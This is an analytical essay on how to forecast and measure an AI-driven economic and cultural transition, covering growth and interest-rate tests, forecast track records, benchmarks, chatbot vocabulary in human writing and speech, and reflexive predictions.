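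The version that Nordhaus (2021) published includes six tests of production. The table gives each expected sign and the result for the United States.

| Expected as a singularity approaches | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Growth was slowing |
| Almost all income goes to owners of capital | Their share was rising by about half a point a year, and would take roughly a century to approach 100% |
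| Capital goods become very cheap | Outside computing, prices were falling fairly slowly |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital was falling slowly relative to output |
| Information becomes most of the capital stock | Its share was rising, but would take more than a century to dominate |
| Wages grow faster | Wage growth was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Four of the six signs were absent or trended in the opposite direction, and the other two implied that it was about a hundred years away or more. These results predate the AI systems of the 2020s. Jones and colleagues' later data on American productivity, which run to 2022, also show no acceleration.

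The tests are better at detecting a transition that has begun than one that is still twenty years away. Suppose these results had a 90% chance of occurring if a fast transition was coming by 2045, and a 98% chance if it was not. They would lower a 0.2 probability of such a transition only to about 0.19. The hundred-year extrapolations assume that present trends continue, so a sudden change could make them irrelevant. A positive result would be much more informative, because a sharp rise in both productivity growth and capital's share of income would be hard to explain without a major change in production.

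Nordhaus also shows why forecasts of what machines can do need an economic argument. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon expected computers to become able to do anything a person could do, but he expected productivity to keep rising without accelerating much. Nordhaus thinks these two predictions are hard to reconcile, because machines that could replace people in every task would probably make productivity grow far faster. If machines do become that capable and productivity does not accelerate, the economic part of the theory is wrong.

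### Interest rates

Productivity figures describe the recent past, whereas the price of a thirty-year bond depends on what investors expect over the next thirty years. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would rise if investors expected transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save. Either belief leaves less money to lend, which pushes rates up.

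A standard equation in economics expresses the part about growth:

r = ρ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the interest rate is 3%. If they became certain of 10% growth, the rate would be 11%. A yearly chance of extinction raises the rate by about the same amount, so a 1% chance adds about one percentage point.

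Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low long-term real interest rates in early 2023 that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years. Their argument works best for ruling out that investors were nearly certain of it. If investors gave 10% growth only a one-in-ten chance and otherwise expected 2%, average expected growth would be 2.8% and the interest rate would be 3.8%, which is 0.8 points higher than if they were certain of 2% growth. Changes in government borrowing or monetary policy could easily hide a difference of that size.

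The direction of the effect is also less certain than the equation implies. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs might save more, especially if they think only people who own capital will share in the gains, and this would push interest rates down. A very productive technology could also push rates up before anyone became richer, because companies would borrow to build data centres.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the paper's simple model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth in consumption, or thought extreme outcomes such as extinction or extraordinary abundance less likely. The result doesn't suggest that investors became convinced after each release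 that a transformation was near. But prices respond only to surprises, so yields could also fall after an impressive release if investors had expected a better one.

Bond prices are useful because investors lose money when they are wrong. But the prices are still evidence about opinion, and a bond trader may know little about AI research. Few traders can profit from correcting a mistake about 2045 if other investors might take twenty years to agree with them.

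### The record so far

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Marcus criticised, is unusual because it described the years before its main events in enough detail to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, who wrote it, compared its early predictions with what happened. They estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later said it was "more like 75%".

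The scenario appeared in April 2025, so an event it placed in December 2027 was due after 32 months. At 65% of the predicted pace, that event would take about 49 months and happen around May 2029. At 75%, it would take about 43 months and happen around November 2028. This is a fairly good result for such a bold scenario, although its creators graded it themselves and the average depends on how much weight each measure gets.

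The grade also covers the least controversial part of *AI 2027*. The scenario becomes extraordinary when AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates, but the predictions graded so far mostly concern how quickly systems improve before then. Someone who predicted the same early progress followed by a plateau would have earned the same grade. To compare the scenario with skeptics' views, a grader would need skeptics' forecasts of the same quantities, made at the same time.

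The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, repeatedly asks a panel of experts for such forecasts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To meet the definition, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

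The institute itself has warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Forecasters in its 2022 tournament also underestimated progress. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The two groups' Brier scores for this question are about 0.96 and 0.83, close to the worst possible.

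This is a reason to move the panel's dates for similar technical achievements earlier. How far to move its date for general intelligence is less clear, because people who underestimate progress in mathematics might be right that other professional work is harder to automate. The tournament also shows a danger in reciprocal scoring. It would have penalized a forecaster who gave the Olympiad result a 50% chance for being far from the other forecasters, even though that forecast was much closer to the outcome.

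The forecasting website Metaculus provides a longer record of changing opinion. At the start of 2022, its median date for the first general AI system was in the 2050s. Little more than a year later, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared, it was in the early 2030s. In July 2026 it was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. A separate question with a lower standard, "weakly general AI", then had a median of August 2028, later than its 2023 median of 2026 or 2027.

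A large change in a forecast can be a good response to surprising news. A steady drift in one direction is more suspicious, because forecasters who can predict that their estimate will be five years earlier by next spring should change it now. Metaculus forecasts moved more than twenty years earlier in a short time and have changed much less since, which looks more like a response to a surprise than a steady drift.

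Predicted dates can also move later without forecasters losing confidence. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the median wait is about 6.6 years, however long people have already waited, so each year without the event moves the median date one year later. A critic who treats each postponement as a new failure would be counting the same disappointment several times. But a forecaster who keeps moving the date without lowering the yearly probability has not used the years without the event as evidence.

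The institute's date of 2050 and the Metaculus date of 2032 are for different achievements, so averaging them would be meaningless. Neither date is a forecast of cultural transition, which could come well before or well after general intelligence.

### What a benchmark result can show

Benchmarks provide most of the early evidence about these forecasts because they are quick to run and easy to score. They can also make predictions precise. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues give the example of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. Russell and Norvig correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997.

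That forecast was right about chess but had almost no implications for the rest of culture. Chess programs changed how professionals prepared and how people watched games, but they did not change who taught children or who made scientific discoveries. The benchmark measured the ability it was intended to, but most of the world's work did not depend on that ability.

More general benchmarks reduce this problem without removing it. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues note that benchmarks are often poor measures of complicated human skills such as understanding language. Measures that improve smoothly can be especially hard to interpret. A language model's error in predicting text falls steadily as developers use more computing power, but no one can tell from that error which jobs the model can do. Scores on practical tasks are easier to interpret but harder to extrapolate, because they tend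 to jump.

Even a perfect benchmark would leave much of the question open. Suppose the probability of 0.2 for a fast transition comes from a 0.5 chance that machines acquire the necessary abilities in time and a 0.4 chance that society then changes quickly:

0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

Even conclusive benchmark evidence that machines had these abilities would raise the probability only to 0.4. If machines still lacked them at the deadline, the probability would fall to zero. Benchmarks can therefore rule out a transition by a certain date more decisively than they can show that one is coming.

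Many benchmark results do much less than that because almost everyone expected them. If a record score has a 95% chance of occurring when a transition is coming and a 90% chance when one is not, seeing it raises the probability of a transition from 0.2 to only 0.21. The Olympiad result was more informative because forecasters had considered it very unlikely. It should have changed their estimates of how fast machine mathematics improves, and perhaps of how fast other abilities do. But it gave them little reason to change the other figure in the calculation, the 0.4 chance that people would reorganise their lives around the machines.

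## Measuring cultural change, and predictions that change their own outcome

Researchers who want to know whether machines are changing culture have to measure culture more directly than economic output or benchmark scores do, because neither shows whether people have begun to speak, learn or live differently. They can measure, for example, how fast practices spread, which words people use, how the meanings of words shift, and how varied people's songs and stories are.

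### Adoption, vocabulary, variety and meaning

The simplest measure is the share of people who have adopted a practice, but equal changes in percentage points can mislead. Growth from 5% to 10% doubles the number of users, while growth from 90% to 95% hardly changes it. Researchers often use the odds instead, p/(1 − p) for a share p, which slightly more than double in both cases. When people pick up a practice from existing users, its odds tend to grow at a steady rate, so a rise in that rate suggests that something has sped up transmission.

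Word counts are easy to collect and can cover centuries of text. A researcher calculates how often a word would appear if earlier trends continued, then compares this with how often it does appear. However, vocabulary can change without much else in a culture changing.

Variety needs a formula, because counting the number of styles ignores how popular each one is. A common choice is the effective number of styles, one divided by the sum of their squared shares. Ten equally popular styles of music have an effective number of 10. If one style has 55% of the audience and the other nine have 5% each, the effective number is

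1 / (0.55² + 9 × 0.05²) ≈ 3.1

The result depends on how the researcher draws the categories. Someone who divides the dominant style into eleven subgenres with 5% each gets an effective number of 20 from the same audience.

Researchers measure meaning with an embedding, a map on which words or texts with similar meanings lie close together. A program builds the map from large amounts of text by placing words near each other if they appear in similar contexts. Guilbeault and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans that used such maps to trace social class through the twentieth century. Golf lay towards the affluent end of the map and boxing towards the other. The markers of class changed over the century, but its basic dimensions remained remarkably stable.

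Measures of culture based only on text are also incomplete. Guilbeault and colleagues report that gender stereotypes are consistently stronger in online images than in online text, so such measures would understate these stereotypes.

### Measuring one word in two periods

Suppose a simplified map has two dimensions, one for closeness to words about people and one for closeness to words about machines. In texts from 2016 the word "tutor" lies at (12, 5), and in texts from 2026 it lies at (5, 12). Both points are 13 units from the centre of the map. The usual measure of movement is cosine distance, which depends only on direction. It is 0 for two points in the same direction and 1 for two points at right angles:

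1 − (12 × 5 + 5 × 12) / (13 × 13) ≈ 0.29

This number means little without a comparison. The researcher could split the 2016 texts into two random halves and build a map from each. If "tutor" differs by 0.04 between the halves, that much movement is noise. A word that machines should not affect, such as "river", might have moved by 0.05 since 2016, which shows the ordinary drift of the language. And if "tutor" moved by only 0.08 between 2006 and 2016, its meaning has changed more than three times as fast since then.

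The two maps also need the same orientation. A program that builds them separately orients each one arbitrarily, and a quarter turn would put every word at a distance of 1 from its old position even if no meaning had changed. Researchers therefore rotate one map until words with stable meanings line up. They also need the same mixture of sources in both periods, since having more technology websites in one collection would by itself move "tutor" closer to words about machines.

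Even a carefully measured result of 0.29 shows only that people write about tutors differently. Researchers would need to survey how children learn to find out whether more children learn from machines.

### Chatbot words in human writing and speech

Vocabulary provides some of the clearest evidence that machines already affect culture. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They projected each word's earlier trend forward to 2024 and looked for words that appeared far more often than expected. "Delves" was more than twenty times as common as its trend implied. They concluded that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts. This is a minimum because the method misses abstracts that a chatbot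 edited without adding any of the words it tends to overuse.

New subjects can also change vocabulary, but the pandemic mostly added nouns, such as the names of the disease and its treatments. The excess words of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives, which are matters of style, so chatbots are a much better explanation than a change of topic. The study does not show that any scientist learned a word from a machine, since an author can paste in a sentence containing "delves" and never use the word again.

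Speech is a better test of learning. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analysed about 740,000 hours of academic talks on YouTube and conversational podcasts. They identified words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, including "delve" and "meticulous", and estimated how often people would have said them if ChatGPT had not existed. Actual use rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release.

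Some lecturers may have read out scripts that a chatbot wrote, though this is less likely in a podcast conversation. Speakers could also have picked the words up from colleagues or papers, in which case chatbots influenced them indirectly. Like the evidence from professional Go, the study lacks an unexposed comparison group, which here would be similar speakers who never encountered chatbot text. The timing still makes a purely human fashion hard to believe, although saying "delve" more often is a very small cultural change.

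AI may also be reducing the variety of scientific research. Guilbeault and colleagues cite several studies on this. One of them, Hao and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), analysed about 41 million papers and found that research using AI covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. Scientists tend to use AI where data are plentiful, so part of the narrowing could reflect which problems suit AI rather than AI's effect on the scientists who adopt it.

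Experiments can separate the two explanations because the researchers decide who uses the machine. Guilbeault and colleagues describe work by Glickman and Sharot in which small errors of judgement grew into larger biases as people interacted repeatedly with AI. The participants did not notice how much the AI was influencing them. It is harder to say whether such effects last after people leave the laboratory.

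### Forecasting attitudes with an old model

If culture limits how people react to something new, a model of their culture should be able to predict the reaction. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) tested this by using GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to forecast how American liberals and conservatives would divide over COVID-19. GPT-3's training text ended in October 2019, before anyone had heard of the disease.

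Kozlowski and colleagues began each prompt with a speaker who declared a party, an ideology and a vote in the 2016 presidential election. The researchers then stated that a pandemic had become a major political issue, named a controversy such as compulsory face masks, and left the model to complete the speaker's opinion. They covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times for each side, which produced 179,000 answers. They used an embedding to measure whether each answer was closer to a phrase such as "good idea" or to its opposite.

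A forecast counted as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as people in later surveys. The model was right in 84% of cases. It predicted that liberals would support vaccination, mask mandates and closing businesses more than conservatives would. The simulated speakers' justifications for their answers differed mainly over freedom, safety and trust in institutions. The model's clearest mistake was predicting that conservatives would be more supportive of requiring proof of vaccination on planes and in bars.

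A coin toss would have been right half the time, but a fairer comparison is the simple rule that liberals favour caution and conservatives favour personal choice. It correctly predicts the answer to the question about proof of vaccination, so it might well have beaten the model. But the rule seemed less obvious in 2019 than it does now. Kozlowski and colleagues point to psychological research linking conservatism with fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. Liberals also had a history of distrusting vaccines.

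Most of the 49 issues concern this same choice between caution and freedom. A model that correctly predicted how the parties would divide on that choice would get most of the issues right, so the 84% is much weaker evidence than the same score on 49 independent issues would be.

### Keeping later information out

This kind of test works only if the answers were not in the model's training data. GPT-3's training text was written before the pandemic, which rules out the most obvious form of leakage. Kozlowski and colleagues also checked their method on older issues such as abortion and gun control, where it gave the right direction on 35 of 37 questions. This let them test the prompts without using the pandemic results, although the training data included plenty of text about those older issues.

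The questions still contained some later information. People who had lived through the pandemic chose the 49 issues, and the prompt described each one as controversial. The study therefore tests whether a model from 2019 could predict which side each party would take, but not whether it could have predicted that masks would become political. The embedding used to grade the answers came from a newer model, whose training data may have included text about the pandemic. That probably matters less, because the embedding only had to distinguish approval from disapproval.

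Researchers can also test predictions against unpublished results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The experiments had measured 476 effects on a total of 105,165 people. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters. For experiments that were still unpublished, and could not have been in the training text, the correlation was 0.90, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the model's accuracy.

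A correlation can be high even if every prediction is double the true effect, so the figure shows only that the model ranked the effects well. The experiments also measured how people respond to a message within minutes, which is much easier to predict than a society's habits in twenty years.

### Simultaneous discoveries

Scientists often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Guilbeault and colleagues think this happens because a shared culture leads different minds towards the same ideas. If so, a good enough map of the culture should show where the next discovery will occur.

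The main evidence they cite is *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025). (Munjung Kim, who led this work, is not the Kim behind the study of reasoning models.) The study's program follows random chains of citations from paper to paper and gives each paper two positions on a map, one for the earlier work it builds on and one for the later work that builds on it. A large cosine distance between the two positions suggests that the paper is disruptive, because later researchers no longer rely on what came before it.

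An older index of disruption fails when two disruptive papers cite each other. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, on the same day. Their papers cited each other and so ranked in about the bottom 1% on the older index. Without those citations, they would have ranked in the top 4% and top 1%. On the new measure, they rank in the top 5% and top 7%.

Papers that report the same discovery should also have nearly the same position for later work, since other scientists use them in the same way. Kim and colleagues looked for the closest pairs of papers that the American Physical Society published in the same year and found 18,417. They checked the 80 papers with more than 300 citations and confirmed 64 as simultaneous discoveries. But in 30 of these, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. Only 34 of the 80, about 43%, were independent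 discoveries of the kind that supports the theory.

The map can identify twin papers only in hindsight because it uses citations from after the discoveries, so Guilbeault and colleagues overstate the result when they describe it as predicting which papers will appear as twins. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a paper's impact at an earlier date would require retraining the model on citations up to that date. To make a real forecast, researchers would use only work published through, say, 1970 to list the problems that several groups were about to solve. They would then compare the list with what those groups had found by 1975.

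Guilbeault and colleagues propose a similar test of the historian Paul Forman's argument that German culture after the First World War, with its revolt against determinism, made physicists receptive to quantum mechanics. If Forman was right, quantum mechanics should lie closer to earlier work on a map built from German culture of the time than on one built from a different culture with the same technical knowledge. Researchers would have to invent the second culture or assemble it from other places, which gives them a lot of freedom to get the result they expect.

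### The uncertainty principle for AI

Both Kozlowski's forecast and the map of physics came from tools that were largely separate from the culture they described. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that this separation is ending, because the technology that describes culture now also writes, persuades and recommends. In their example, a pollster discovers a new group of voters. Campaigns then write messages for that group, the messages change what its members believe, and the pollster's description, though accurate at first, becomes a poor guide to the next election.

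Guilbeault and colleagues call their general claim an uncertainty principle for generative AI. The claim is that as instruments measure a culture's present position more precisely, they become worse at predicting where it will go. The name comes from the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who showed that nobody can know both the position and the momentum of a particle exactly. The product of the two uncertainties can't fall below a fixed constant. The cultural version has no constant and no equation. Guilbeault and colleagues call the name playful and deny that it describes a fundamental law.

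The mechanism behind the analogy is plausible. Engineers invented the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, in 2017, and within about a year Google had used it to build a model for analysing text and OpenAI one for producing text. Guilbeault and colleagues infer that anyone who can build the first kind can soon build the second. Han and colleagues describe a more ordinary version of the problem, in which people change their behaviour because an algorithm classifies them, and the algorithm's owners then have to retrain it on the new behaviour.

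There is little evidence for the principle itself. Guilbeault and colleagues cite research on model collapse and on AI making culture more uniform. Those studies show that machines change culture, but they don't compare the accuracy of forecasts before and after the change. Greater uniformity could even make culture easier to predict, since a forecaster who knows what the dominant model tends to write knows roughly what many people will read. It is also unclear whether measurement is improving everywhere. Guilbeault and colleagues report that AI-generated respondents now pass standard survey quality checks at high rates, which makes even current opinion harder to measure.

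The word "delve" is a small example of a measurement altering what it measured. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Geng and Trotta found that scientists' use of the word dropped soon after people began pointing it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while less notorious words such as "significant" kept spreading. Authors may have started deleting "delve", or AI companies may have adjusted their models. Either way, a forecaster could have predicted the drop by expecting embarrassment over the word, but not by extending the earlier trend.

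### When a forecast affects the outcome

A reflexive prediction changes the outcome it is about, because people or machines act on it. This does not always make accurate forecasting impossible. Suppose that 30% of students would use an AI tutor next year if nobody published a forecast, and that every point in a published forecast persuades another 0.4% of students to try one. If the forecast is f, the outcome is

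30 + 0.4 × f

A forecaster who publishes 30% will see 42% and look too cautious, while one who publishes 50% will see exactly 50%, because that forecast allows for its own effect. However, the strength of the reaction is hard to know. If it is 0.2 instead of 0.4, the forecast that comes true is 37.5%, and if it is 0.6, the forecast is 75%. A little uncertainty about how people will react can therefore make the outcome very uncertain. This is probably the most defensible form of the uncertainty principle.

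Fisher and Severini apply the same idea to predictions of the transition. They argue that belief in an inevitable AI transformation creates such intense pressure to get there first that companies and governments will do almost anything to bring it about. If advanced AI does become inevitable, they write, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This turns Vinge's argument about competition into a warning about forecasts like his. They think doubt leaves governments and companies more room to decide what happens.

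The race explains effort better than success, because belief cannot make an impossible machine work. Belief can also work against the race by prompting calls for regulation. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later the UN Secretary-General cited such warnings when he proposed measures towards governing AI globally. Fisher and Severini don't measure which reaction is stronger. Their argument affects how to grade a successful forecast, since a prediction of rapid progress could come true because investors believed it, even if the theory behind it was wrong.

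### Sealed forecasts and comparison groups

As a precaution, a forecaster can seal a forecast by depositing it with a third party, or by publishing only a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Nobody else can then act on the prediction, and the forecaster can't revise it after the event. A sealed forecast about AI tutors should give 30%, and graders could compare it directly with the outcome. But sealing one forecast does little good if newspapers are full of similar ones. Sealing also fails when the forecaster can influence the result. For example, the head of an AI company can order the research that would make the prediction true.

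Researchers can use comparison groups to measure how strong the reaction is. Suppose they randomly choose half of a large group of schools and show their students the forecast of 30%. If 42% of those students then use an AI tutor, compared with 30% in the other schools, the forecast added 12 percentage points, which gives a reaction strength of 12/30, or 0.4. Students in different schools talk to one another, so the real effect might be somewhat larger than the measured one. Han and colleagues suggest similar experiments on online platforms, where some users would see content chosen to keep them engaged and others would see content chosen for its diversity.

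The same approach could test the uncertainty principle. Each year, researchers could freeze a language model, seal its forecasts for the following year, and score them separately for areas where AI is common, such as online advertising, and areas where it is rare. They would compare the two because a war or a recession may make forecasts worse everywhere. Suppose the average Brier score, where lower is better, rises from 0.15 to 0.17 where AI is rare and from 0.15 to 0.22 where it is common. The extra 0.05 would be evidence for the principle, provided the questions in both areas stayed about equally difficult. If the scores rose equally, or fell where AI was common, that would be evidence against it.

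A worldwide transition is much harder to test this way, because there is no second world in which nobody predicted it. Countries that adopt AI late, or languages that chatbots handle badly, could serve as partial comparisons for a few years. But the governments and companies involved would still read the same forecasts as everyone else, and might hurry to catch up because of them.
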